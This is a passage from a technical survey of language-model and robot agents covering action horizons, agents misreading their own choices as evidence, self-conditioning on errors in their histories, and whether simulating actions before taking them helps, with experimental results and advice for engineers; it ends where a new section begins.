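On the conveyor belt, AAC never beat the best fixed horizon. Li and colleagues explain that the sampled actions vary both in unfamiliar scenes and in scenes where several actions work equally well, and a new observation may not improve the choice in either case. The actions agree when the policy is confident, and it can be confident about an object that is about to move. Disagreement within an ensemble has the same weakness, as the locked fire door showed.

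Adaptive methods can also reduce queries without improving the success rate. When a real robot arm had to place objects on a plate, PACE succeeded in 88% of attempts and a fixed horizon of five actions in 87%, but PACE used 85% fewer queries per successful attempt. That reduction matters if queries are slow or need a lot of compute. Otherwise, the simpler fixed schedule does about as well.

No trigger can make up for a policy that doesn't respond to new observations. In one failed run, a robot was trying to put a pen into a case that stayed only partly open. PACE observed again after seven actions, then after six more. Each new image showed that the case was partly open, but the policy kept moving the pen towards it.

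For a single task, an engineer should start by trying several fixed horizons. The best horizon can differ widely between tasks, even on one robot. It was 8 actions for stacking bowls and 37 for emptying a bin. If short horizons do badly, the engineer should give the policy a longer history and repeat the test. A speed-based trigger is the easiest adaptive method to try next. It is most useful for a robot with many tasks, where tuning the horizon by hand for each would take too long. Learned stopping makes sense when a good simulator is available and the remaining failures come from bad timing.

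All of these triggers set a block's length when the policy predicts the block. If someone moves the object after the block has started, the robot won't respond until the block ends, which may take a second at 50 actions a second. Where that delay could hurt someone or break something, the robot needs a separate check at every step, such as a force sensor that stops the arm on unexpected contact. It also needs a maximum block length short enough for the fastest change it is likely to meet.

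## When an agent treats its own outputs as evidence

A longer history helped some robots continue what they were doing instead of starting over at each new observation. But an agent's history also contains its own past choices and, if the agent is built on a language model, its own text. This can mislead the agent in two ways. It may treat its own choice as evidence of a fact it never observed, or it may imitate the mistakes in its history and make more of them. These problems are easy to confuse because errors lead to more errors in both cases, but they have different causes and remedies.

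### The prize and the frog

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) uses an example with two boxes to explain the first mistake. One box holds a prize and the other a frog, and each is equally likely to hold the prize. An expert knows which box holds the prize and always opens that one. A model learns from many recordings that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew beforehand.

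The model predicts the expert well. Before the expert moves, it gives each box a probability of 1/2. When the expert opens box 1, the model infers that the prize is there, and it is right every time.

Now the model has to choose a box itself. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks at random, say box 1. Suppose it then treats this choice just as it treated the expert's. Bayes' rule gives

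P(prize in box 1 | chose box 1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1.

Here 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and 0 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. The model now assigns probability 1 to winning. It would have done the same if it had picked box 2, though it wins only half the time.

The 1 and the 0 are the wrong numbers to use, because they describe someone who knows where the prize is. The model chose blindly, so it had a probability of ½ of picking box 1 wherever the prize was. With the right numbers,

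P(prize in box 1 | do(chose box 1)) = (½ × ½) / (½ × ½ + ½ × ½) = ½.

The *do-operator*, written do(…), marks a value that someone has set from outside, cutting it off from its usual causes. The expert's choice depended on the location of the prize, and do(…) removes that link. It keeps the links that lead forward from the choice, since the box the model opens still determines what it finds. The chance of winning is therefore

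P(prize | do(chose box 1)) = 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½.

In statistical terms, the first calculation *conditions* on the action and the second treats it as an *intervention*. Ortega and colleagues conclude that an agent can learn from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves. Choosing box 1 is no evidence of where the prize is, but finding a frog in box 1 shows that the prize is in box 2.

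The delivery robot could make this mistake if it had learned its routes from a caretaker who took the fire door only on days when it was unlocked. In the recordings, every attempt to use the door succeeds. If the robot heads for the door on a guess and then treats that choice as evidence, as it would the caretaker's, it will become sure that the door is unlocked, even if its log contains no false entries.

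### When losing makes the agent more confident

Looking inside the box once corrects the mistake, but noisy observations may not. Ortega and colleagues also simulated five slot machines, where one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which machine is best and plays it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The model imitates the expert without knowing which machine is best.

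Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats its own choice as evidence, the choice raises its probability that machine 3 is the best from 20% to 60%, and the loss then lowers it to 33%, which is still higher than before it played. If it treats the choice as an intervention, the loss lowers the probability from 20% to 8%. A model that treats its choices as evidence doubles its odds in favour of machine 3, relative to each of the other machines, every time it plays machine 3 and loses.

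Ortega and colleagues show three runs of 20 plays for each method. In one run, the conditioning model played machine 3 19 times, although that machine paid out only five times. In another, it also settled on a wrong machine, and in the third it found the best one. In all three runs with interventions, the model was mostly playing the best machine by the end. Six runs illustrate the difference more than they test it, but the arithmetic explains the pattern.

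### When the problem disappears

The mistake requires a hidden common cause, something the agent can't see that influenced both the expert's action and the outcome. If the expert knew only what the agent can see, conditioning and intervening lead to the same prediction. The problem also disappears when observations reveal the hidden fact, such as a label on the box or a window that lets the robot see the bolt. Partly informative observations reduce the difference between the two predictions.

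*Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (2022) adds that hidden causes matter more when the environment is very random or the expert is nearly deterministic. Both conditions fit the examples above. When an expert is always right, its choices are strong evidence, so an agent that mistakes its own choice for the expert's is badly misled. If outcomes are random, the agent needs to see more of them to correct the mistake.

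Training can teach a model not to treat its own actions as evidence. In *counterfactual teaching*, a method from Ortega and colleagues, the agent chooses an action and continues from there. An expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what the right action would have been, and training raises the probability the agent gives to that action. Because the agent's own choices don't depend on the hidden fact during training, it learns not to infer anything about that fact from them.

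This requires an expert who can be consulted on demand. A fixed set of recordings is not enough in general, because when the agent chooses differently from the recorded expert, the recordings don't show what would have happened under the same hidden conditions. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* presents a method that can infer the hidden cause from recordings in some cases. The method worked on slot machines and small decision problems, which are much simpler than what an agent faces when it learns from the web.

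Language models learn from text by people who knew things they didn't write down. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (2024) compares this to a model trained on the trades of an investor with private information. The recorded trades all made money, so the model predicts a profit from whatever trade it makes. Similarly, a language model that guesses that Maxwell wrote a text may then treat its own sentence as information from someone who knew who wrote it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the conversation makes the hidden facts clear, and large when it leaves them ambiguous and the model can't get more information.

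### A running sum with planted mistakes

Language models also get worse on tasks where nothing is hidden. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a list of 100 common five-letter words, each with a value between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running sum. The list stayed in view, and the model had to answer without first writing out any steps.

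Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but accuracy on single turns fell as the task went on. Within 15 turns, Qwen3-32B, the best of the smaller models, had made at least one mistake in more than half its runs. If errors were independent and equally likely at every step, half the runs would still be perfect after ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps, where p is the accuracy of a single step. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%.

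Either the growing length of the context or the errors in it could have caused the fall. To tell them apart, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model made the right change to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so that a mistake carried forward didn't count as a new one. If the recorded total is 50 but should be 57, and the next word is worth −64, then −14 is a correct answer.

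Even with no errors in the record, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the researchers planted more errors, an effect they call *self-conditioning*. Their explanation is that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with more mistakes.

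Three models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record contained no errors, which suggests that length alone was no longer much of a problem for models of that size. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the record rose.

Sinha and colleagues tried several remedies:

- Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering kept a stable accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not have this effect.
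- Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped Gemma 3 12B, and the shorter the window, the longer the model lasted. This works for a running sum because the latest total contains everything the next step needs.
- Asking the model to recheck its earlier total at every turn gave mixed results. Gemma 3 models improved at first, then ran out of context because of all the extra text. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

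A robot that has to remember which doors it has tried can't simply drop its older turns. *LEAD* (2026) compares shortening the context with dividing a task into isolated steps, and finds that isolation improves the reliability of execution more.

Sinha and colleagues also looked for the effect in agents on more realistic tasks. From notes on failed runs, they estimated that about 20% of failures on GAIA (a set of research questions), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a text-based household) resembled self-conditioning. These estimates are weak evidence that self-conditioning caused the failures, since an agent may repeat a mistake either because it saw the first one in its history or because the weakness behind the first one remains.

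In a separate test, the models received all the words at once. OpenAI's GPT-5 could add up 2,176 values with at least 80% accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4 could add up 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. Newer models have passed these 2025 limits, as well as the 15 turns of Qwen3-32B. The experiment with planted errors remains more useful because it isolates a cause.

### Errors that spread and errors that only persist

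*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) applies the same idea to a task with no running total. The model had to replace each letter of a DNA sequence with its partner, swapping A with T and C with G, so a mistake in one letter did not make later letters harder to work out. Corrupting earlier letters in the model's output still made the next one more likely to be wrong. Correcting earlier mistakes reduced errors, but by less than corruption increased them.

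Errors anywhere in the output mattered, and the share of errors in the whole output had about twice the effect of the share in the last ten letters. An engineer who repairs only the latest entries in an agent's record may therefore leave much of the problem in place. Output length had a separate effect, but 95% of the decline due to length had happened by about the 67th letter.

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored different kinds of error separately. Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, received 400 ledger records one at a time. For each record, it had to write how many it had processed, add two numbers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before. In 20 runs, or 8,000 steps, the model never miscounted, but its first mistakes about repeated codes rose from 0.19% of steps in the first half of a run to 1.1% in the second.

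That rise remained when Serval looked only at steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history. Imitation can't explain those late mistakes, though Serval found only five on each of the two machines it used. Many late mistakes were false alarms, in which the model reported a new code as a repeat.

The model also lost count in all 20 runs when Serval put a block of irrelevant text before each record, while its additions showed no clear change. In another test, Serval altered one of the model's own answers so that the count was ten too high, and the model carried the wrong count forward in all 20 runs. When each later message began with the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps, again in all 20 runs.

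The altered count persisted, but the model made no new mistakes. It kept adding one at each step, as the task required, and each of those steps would have been correct by the measure Sinha and colleagues used. The remedy for a persistent error like this is to re-anchor the model to the correct count, and Serval's results suggest that doing so once may not be enough. With irrelevant text before every record, the model lost count in 15 of 20 runs of 200 steps. It never lost count when each message also stated the correct count, but it lost count in 19 runs when meaningless text of the same length replaced that statement.

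Serval also tried giving a single reminder just after the first error. Four of the 15 runs then kept the right count to the end, and five never recovered it. In all these tests, the correct count came from Serval's program. A deployed agent would need an equally reliable source outside the model.

### How far reasoning helps

Reasoning protects a model less when the flawed record is a whole argument. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with a wrong solution and told them to check the solution before writing their own. The table shows percentage accuracy on 21 fairly hard problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each.

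| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4 | 99.4 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1 | 84.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 |

The strongest models lost little, but Gemini 3 Pro still dropped from 94.2% to 90.4% on a different competition. The drafts came from open-weight models, so the mistakes that misled Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 were not their own.

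Cheng and colleagues compared the structure of models' answers to a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make 24. When models were given a wrong draft, their new solutions resembled it more closely than solutions written without a draft did. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect. Some models recovered when they found the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B still did badly.

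Cheng and colleagues then trained GPT-OSS-20B to start over whenever it found an error in a draft. On one set of problems, this raised its accuracy when given a wrong draft from 17.5% to 40.6%, compared with 51.9% without a draft. The trained model also made less use of correct drafts.

These results are compatible with the immunity that Sinha and colleagues found. Their reasoning models did not refer back to earlier answers while working out new ones, whereas Cheng and colleagues' prompt made the models examine an incorrect draft. Reasoning may help mainly by letting a model work out an answer without consulting the flawed record, and may protect it less when it has to read that record.

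Deleting old reasoning from an agent's history can also do harm. Sinha and colleagues removed it between turns, but in *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (Pai and Xian, 2026), removing it badly hurt performance. GPT-OSS-120B had to compute an MD5 checksum through 196 tool calls, carrying four large numbers exactly from one call to the next. On the better of two providers' servers, it got the right answer in 21 of 34 completed runs, each with far more steps than Qwen3-32B had managed on the running sum. Another 71 runs never produced an answer, some because the researchers stopped them during development.

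When Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context, its success rate fell sharply. Moving that reasoning to the visible part of the model's messages didn't help, and those runs usually failed within the first 24 calls. Engineers should therefore find out where an agent keeps its working state before deleting anything from its context.

### A clean record of a world that is still wrong

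Sinha and colleagues could correct a record without side effects because their task had nothing outside the record that needed correcting. When an agent books a table or changes a database, editing the transcript does not undo the booking or the change.

In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) took 319 situations in which an agent filling in a plan, such as a week's meals, had stored a wrong value. They edited the transcript, left the wrong value in place, and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. They scored the new model by the share of the next two or three unfinished or wrong entries it got right.

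| What the transcript contained | Entries put right |
|---|---|
| The original error | 50% |
| The error and a note with no useful content | 51% |
| The error and a note giving the correct value | 66% |
| The correct value, as if the agent had stored it | 44% |

The second and third transcripts had the same length. The last two both contained the correct value, but only the note made it clear that the stored value was still wrong. The new model did worse with the rewritten transcript than with the untouched one. Most of the loss fell on entries other than the one marked as done, and Pakhomov and colleagues have no explanation for that part. The rest may have occurred because the model had no reason to return to an entry marked as done.

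In a second experiment, the researchers used simulated everyday apps. Just after an agent had changed a database, they made the transcript report either success or failure, and either kept the change or undid it. The figures are the share of tasks that the next model completed.

| Transcript reports | Change undone | Change still there |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 28% | 49% |
| Failure | 45% | 38% |

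The true report led to better results than the false one in either state of the database. The wording may explain part of the difference, since the failure message included an explicit statement that no data had changed. Even so, an engineer who wants to clean up an agent's history should first fix the error itself. If that isn't possible, it is safer to leave the error visible and add the correction beside it. Recording an imagined outcome in the history as if it had happened carries the same risk as a false report of success.

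### Do the two mistakes have a common cause?

The prize-or-frog mistake can't explain the fall in accuracy on the running sum. The prompt gave all the words and their values, so nothing about the task was hidden, and conditioning and intervening would give the same answer. Imitation can't explain the prize-or-frog mistake either. The model makes that mistake on its first choice, when the record contains no errors to copy, so correcting its history would not prevent it.

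They might be related through a hidden cause, the author's carelessness. A page of wrong sums probably has a careless author, so a model that has learned to predict such pages should expect more wrong sums to follow. A model that treats its own slips as evidence of a careless author would be making the mistake that Ortega and colleagues describe. Sinha and colleagues come close to this idea when they suggest that the model drifts towards a personality that makes errors.

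None of these experiments tests that link. Cheng and colleagues found that models also follow other authors' mistakes, which imitation would explain equally well. Pakhomov and colleagues varied what a transcript reported about the world, but didn't check whether a model infers anything about a hidden fact from its own choice. A direct test would show a model the same errors under two labels. One label would present them as the model's own random slips, and the other as the work of an author whose skill the model has to judge. If the model doesn't treat its own slips as evidence about the author, its later accuracy should depend on the label.

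An engineer can still test an agent for each mistake separately. To test for imitation, the engineer corrects the errors in a history without changing its length, replays it in a task where only the record matters, and checks whether later accuracy recovers. To test for self-delusion, the engineer compares the probability the agent gives to a hidden fact just before and just after it acts, with no new observation in between. For the two boxes, that probability should stay at 1/2 until the lid is open.

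## Whether language-model agents gain from simulating before they act

Several recent language-model agents write down what each possible action would lead to, then use those forecasts to choose one. This often raises success rates, although the best-controlled test suggests that much of the gain has little to do with predicting the future.

### Simulating each action in words

*Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a web agent called WebDreamer. In one example, the agent is on a shopping site and could open "Office Products", open "Electronics" or type "Disk" into a text box. For each option, a language model writes a short description of how the page would change. The model can also propose a next action and describe its result. It then rates each imagined future as 1 if it completes the task, 0.5 if it is on track and 0 if it is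 wrong, and averages several ratings. "Electronics" scores highest, at 0.8, so the agent clicks it, looks at the real page and repeats the process.

This is model predictive control with sentences in place of states. Gu and colleagues got the best results by imagining only one step ahead.

One argument for simulation is that many actions on the web are irreversible. An agent that explores by trial and error has to undo each attempt, but it can't undo a submitted order. On Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of tasks on live websites, simulation raised the success rate of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 26% to 37% across 100 tasks. On Mind2Web-Live, the rate rose from 20.2% to 25.0%, or five more tasks out of 104.

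VisualWebArena uses copies of websites that researchers can reset, which makes real trial and error possible. WebDreamer's simulation raised success there from 17.6% to 23.6%. A search that tried actions on the pages themselves reached 26.2%, but took over four times as long as WebDreamer.

The gain depended on which model wrote the forecasts. It disappeared on two of the three benchmarks when a general model with 7 billion parameters wrote them. After training on 3.1 million recorded web interactions, the same model did nearly as well as GPT-4o.

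These comparisons have no equivalent of a placebo. Simulation gives the model that rates the options a sentence or two about each action, where it would otherwise read only the action's name. This extra text might help even if the prediction in it is wrong.

### A placebo test in a simulated household

Chen and Chen (2026), in *Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents*, kept a planner like WebDreamer's fixed and changed only the note beside each action. They tested it in ALFWorld, a text-based household environment where an agent finds, cleans, heats and places objects. They could score every choice exactly because a conventional planning program can compute the shortest remaining plan from any state.

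The test covered 1,590 decisions with four options each: one from the planning program, two other possible actions, and one action that could not work at that moment, such as taking an object from a shelf the agent had already left. A random choice would be right about 26% of the time. Each of three open models wrote its own notes and rated each option from 1 to 9. The table shows the percentage of correct choices.

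| Note beside each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| Generic text of the same length | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.2 |
| What the action is meant to achieve | 69.6 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| The model's own simulation | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Simulations shuffled between actions | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true next observation | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

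True observations raised accuracy by 8.1 to 11.0 points, while the models' own simulations changed it by −1.2 to +0.1 points. The models did use the notes, since shuffling them lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points.

In one decision, the agent was standing at a bin where it had just seen a CD it needed. Without notes, Llama rated taking the CD at 7.34 and going to the bin, where it already was, at 6.82. Llama then imagined that the useless move would end with it arriving at the bin and seeing the CD. With that note, the move's rating rose to 7.47, enough to displace the best action. When the note instead gave the environment's real response, "Nothing happens", the rating fell to 5.04.

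Chen and Chen trace the lack of benefit mainly to the models' predictions of whether an action can be carried out at all. Llama predicted success for 86% of the actions that would fail. The two larger models did so for only about a quarter, but their correct warnings were mostly unnecessary because they were about actions the models already rated last without any note. They predicted failure for more than 80% of those actions and for only 62% of the other failing actions.

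Outside knowledge did help Llama, whose accuracy rose by 5.0 points when it read simulations written by Qwen. Llama's simulations, however, lowered the accuracy of the two larger models by about 3 points. Asking a model to check an action's preconditions before simulating it made little difference.

True observations can raise accuracy more than a better simulator could, because they also reveal what is inside closed drawers. When Chen and Chen hid the newly revealed objects, true observations raised accuracy by 7.2 points for Llama but only about 2.5 for the larger models. Most of the larger models' original gain therefore came from information they could get only by looking.

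### Why whole episodes can still improve

Chen and Chen also ran the two larger models through 134 complete games of up to 40 steps. The agent now proposed its own options at each step. The table shows the percentage of games it completed.

| Method | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|
| Act directly, without comparing options | 74.6 | 77.6 |
| Compare options without notes | 81.3 | 70.9 |
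| Compare, with the purpose of each action | 86.6 | 73.9 |
| Compare, with a note recalling past observations | 87.3 | 72.4 |
| Compare, with the model's own simulations | 90.3 | 76.9 |
| Compare, with true next observations | 88.8 | 77.6 |

Simulation raised Qwen's success by 9 points (95% interval 3.7 to 14.2) over comparing options without notes. Simulation did about as well as true observations, although most of what Qwen imagined was wrong. When the agent went to a new place because a simulation showed the target object there, the object was there only 32% of the time.

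A note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at the place it was considering, or stated that the agent hadn't been there, gave two thirds of the same gain. Chen and Chen conclude that simulation helps mainly by restating what the model already knows just before it chooses. Without a note, the model has to search a long history to work out what "go to shelf 4" would lead to. A simulation of going back to shelf 4 tends to repeat what was on it, so the agent is less likely to go there again. Return visits fell from 39% to 32% of the agent's moves between places.

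This explains how simulation can help over an episode without improving a single decision. Half of the single decisions came at or before the third step, when there was little history to search. Qwen's games without notes lasted 17 steps on average.

The marking probably matters too, because the planning program knows where every object is and the agent doesn't. In 572 of the 1,590 decisions, the right answer was to go to or open a place the agent hadn't yet seen, and a sensible guess counted as wrong if the object was somewhere else. Over a whole game, sensible guesses help because the agent can keep looking. The 32% hit rate was low, but twice the rate at which first visits found the object without notes.

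In one game, for example, the agent had to put a watch in a safe. Without notes, it visited twelve shelves in order, tried two cabinets and the safe, then revisited the twelve shelves and failed. With simulation, it imagined watches in several likely places and searched some of them. It found a watch in a drawer where it had not predicted one, and finished in 16 steps.

Part of the benefit of recall may also have come from a longer memory. The prompt included only the last ten steps, so in a long game a recalled note, unlike a simulation written from that prompt, could restore an observation that had dropped out of it.

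Gemma's results are less encouraging. Simulation improved its choices among options by 6 points, but the agent still did no better than when it acted directly. Comparing only the versions with and without simulation would not have shown this.

The study covers only one-step forecasts in one predictable text environment. Results might differ on web pages or with differently worded forecasts. When Chen and Chen asked for short descriptions of an action's effects, as WebDreamer does, accuracy on single decisions rose by 2.7 points for Llama and fell by about 3 for the larger models.

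### An accurate simulator as an optional tool

If the problem is that a model's own simulations contain nothing new, an accurate simulator should solve it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) gave nine vision-language models an exact copy of their environment, where they could try actions without consequences. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, navigating a house, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in Sokoban.

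Access to the copy changed average success by between −8 and +2 percentage points. Six of the nine models did worse, one stayed the same, and only GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini improved.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B used the copy in 7% of tasks and Llama 4 Maverick in almost all of them, but Maverick's average success fell from 35% to 27%. Some models used a simulator in fewer than 1% of cases, but rates this low occurred only on questions about images, where the simulator was an imperfect video generator and ignoring it may have been reasonable.

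Qian and colleagues report that agents misused the predictions about 15% of the time. In the interactive tasks, agents often simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress. With images, they tended to simulate a single guess to confirm it, when comparing several possibilities would have been more useful. Agents also failed more often on tasks where they called the simulator more, though the difficulty of those tasks could explain both the extra calls and the failures. Requiring the agent to simulate before every action worsened the average result on all four interactive tasks.

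The rules of the experiment may explain some of the loss. In Qian and colleagues' procedure, each simulated action uses one of the agent's limited turns, so an agent that simulates every action once before taking it can take only half as many real actions. Simulated results also stay in the agent's history, which makes the context longer and might encourage self-conditioning if the agent has simulated many bad moves.

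Chen and Chen's planner used true outcomes well because the model had no such decisions to make. A program obtained each option's outcome and listed it beside that option before the model rated the options. An engineer with an accurate simulator should therefore start with this arrangement. If the agent has to call the simulator itself, the engineer should check that the calls sometimes improve its choices.

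### When other people act too

In a household game, nothing changes unless the agent acts, but in a market or an auction the result also depends on what other people do at the same time. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies the second kind of setting using *Diplomacy*, a board game in which seven players write secret orders that all take effect together.

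One study trained language models on records of human games to predict the next board. Qwen3-8B got the whole board right 65.1% of the time when it saw every player's orders, but 20.8% of the time when it saw one player's. Asking it to predict the other players' orders as well raised the lower figure to only 22.9%.

Ni and colleagues then used a trained model to choose among candidate sets of orders. A program scored each predicted board, mostly by how many supply centres (the territories players compete for) the agent would hold. When the model was given the other players' orders, having more candidates led to better results. With ten candidates, using a model trained on 320,000 transitions worked almost as well as using the game's real rules.

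Without the other players' orders, the same model gave the agent almost no benefit. As the number of candidates grew to 32, the predicted gain of the chosen orders kept rising but the realised gain did not, an example of the optimizer's curse in a language model.

Longer plans also succeeded more often in simulation than in the real game. Ni and colleagues counted a game as a success if the agent held at least as many supply centres after ten phases as at the start. When Qwen3-1.7B simulated the other players, plans succeeded 82.8% of the time, but the same orders succeeded 41.2% of the time when the researchers replayed them in the real game. The same agent succeeded in 65.0% of games when it planned on the real board.

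Part of that loss came from acting in open loop, because the replayed orders took no account of the real board. The model's over-optimistic prediction of 82.8% came mostly from predicting the other players' orders wrongly. When it was given everyone's orders, it predicted 55.8% and the replayed plans achieved 50.8%. The opponents were copies of one program that always played the same way in the same position, and human opponents would probably be harder to predict.

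The model was more useful for training. A policy that learned from 1,000 successful real games succeeded in 47.5% of test games. Adding 1,000 games simulated by the model raised this to 53.5%, and adding 1,000 real games instead raised it to 54.0%.

### Giving the simulator documentation

A simulator can gain missing knowledge by reading instructions for the software the agent is using. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) began by testing what language models know without such help. Claude 3.7 Sonnet picked the true next state over a similar false one 86% of the time. But only 65% of its plans for whole tasks matched the correct procedure, and this rose to 95% when it could read relevant tutorials.

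Mei and colleagues' agent retrieves tutorials for its task, uses them to simulate several steps for each option, and ranks the imagined futures against one another. They tested it on parts of OSWorld, a set of tasks in desktop programs, and WebArena, a set of tasks on websites. The table shows success rates in per cent for two of their three models.

| Benchmark and model | Neither | Tutorials only | WebDreamer | R-WoM |
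|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 26.4 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 37.5 |
| OSWorld, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.5 | 27.8 | 31.2 | 38.5 |
| WebArena, Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 21.8 | 22.4 | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| WebArena, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 28.9 | 32.8 | 31.9 | 34.6 |

On OSWorld, tutorials and simulation together did much better than either alone. For Claude on WebArena, tutorials alone gave about two thirds of the gain, so an engineer might reasonably skip the simulation there. R-WoM also simulates and ranks futures differently from WebDreamer, so the tutorials may not explain the whole difference in their results.

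Mei and colleagues wrote tutorials for tasks that had no published ones, using recordings of agents doing other tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate was 45.8% without simulation, 46.4% with WebDreamer and 49.3% with R-WoM. With two older Claude models, WebDreamer did slightly worse than no simulation. Tutorials also made longer rollouts useful. R-WoM did best with about three imagined steps, while WebDreamer's results levelled off and then declined beyond two.

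*Self-Evolving World Models for LLM Agent Planning* (2026) describes a simulator that gains new knowledge from the agent's own experience. The simulator records real transitions and uses its prediction errors to improve later forecasts. It also withholds low-confidence predictions, which makes sense because, in the paper's controlled test, the same agent chose worse actions with noisy forecasts and better ones with perfect forecasts.

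### Letting the agent choose how far to look

Many actions don't need a forecast. In *Imagine-then-Plan*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to choose how many steps to imagine before each action, including none. They first found the number of imagined steps that made an expert's next action most probable, after subtracting a small penalty for each step, and trained the agent to predict that number. Reinforcement learning then adjusted both the agent's actions and how many steps it imagined, again with a penalty for each imagined step.

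With Qwen3-8B, the agent completed 88.6% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 82.1% for the best competing method in the main comparison and 70.7% for an agent that only imitated experts. Without the reinforcement learning stage, it completed 71.4%, hardly more than imitation alone. The main comparison doesn't include an agent trained with the same reinforcement learning but without imagination, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from looking ahead.

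The agent that chose how many steps to imagine succeeded more often than agents with a fixed depth, and used less computation. It also did better than an agent that chose its depth at random. Among fixed depths, success was highest at three imagined steps and fell beyond that, as the predictions became less accurate.

A simpler version leaves the agent's weights unchanged and lets it reflect on the imagined steps. It completed 41.4% of the tasks, compared with 19.3% for a standard agent that reasons and acts without a simulator. Its simulator had trained on records from ALFWorld, so it could provide information about the environment that the agent lacked. The simpler version did worse when Liu and colleagues replaced this simulator with DeepSeek-V3.2, a far larger model without that training, so training on the environment mattered more here than size.

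### Training on summaries of the future

An agent can also learn to forecast as part of its own training. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*Internalizing the Future*, 2026) took recorded agent runs and inserted summaries of what happened next, each with an estimated chance of success. They trained a 2-billion-parameter model on these runs, then taught it a fixed format for writing forecasts. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward the model when events it had forecast happened and when its confidence matched the result.

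The reward for confidence is I − (q − I)², where q is the stated chance of success and I is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A model that is 80% confident gets 0.96 if it succeeds and −0.64 if it fails. At 50% confidence, the figures are 0.75 and −0.25, so the penalty for failure is larger when the model is more confident.

Fine-tuning a model to write forecasts did not help by itself. On seven sets of questions that require searching for information, the model averaged 37.4%, compared with 38.2% for one fine-tuned without forecasts. Zhang and colleagues say the model learned the form of foresight without the ability. When the earlier training had included summaries of the future, forecasts raised the average from 39.9% to 41.8%.

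The full method reached 50.6%, compared with 48.7% for the best rival, which forecast future states without estimating the chance of success. The case for the earlier training is weaker after reinforcement learning, however, because even models without that training then did slightly better with forecasts (47.0%) than without them (46.1%). The study has no placebo like Chen and Chen's, so some of the benefit may come from restating the problem before acting.

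### When to simulate

Simulation is worth trying when the simulator has information that the agent lacks. The simulator may be a stronger model, a model trained on the environment, a model with access to documentation, or an exact copy of the system. If the same model forecasts and chooses using the same information, a note listing earlier observations may work nearly as well with less computation. Engineers should compare both methods with an agent that acts directly, over whole episodes.

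The time lost to a mistake matters as much. Suppose an agent's intended action is wrong one time in ten, and a simulation flags 60% of the wrong actions and 10% of the right ones. Each simulation takes a minute, and each flag leads to a five-minute check that shows whether the action is wrong. On average, simulating and checking take 1.75 minutes per action and prevent 0.06 mistakes. This is worthwhile if a mistake loses the agent more than about 29 minutes, as placing a wrong order might. Opening the wrong menu loses much less time, so the agent should open the menu and look instead of simulating.

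The 60% must count only mistakes that the agent would otherwise make, because warnings about actions it would never choose prevent nothing. Llama's simulations predicted success for most of the actions that would fail, so they would have given little protection against an irreversible mistake. Before making a payment or deleting a file, the agent should therefore check in the real system that it has the right account or file, rather than rely on a simulated success.

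## Keeping a long-running language-model agent tied to observation

Suppose a software agent has to move 40 customer accounts from an old billing system to a new one and then delete the originals. Checking the new system just before the deletion would protect the customers, but the agent bases most of its smaller decisions on the text of its own history. By the thirtieth account, its belief that the first one arrived safely rests on a line in that text, and the line may be false.

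### How a false state enters the record

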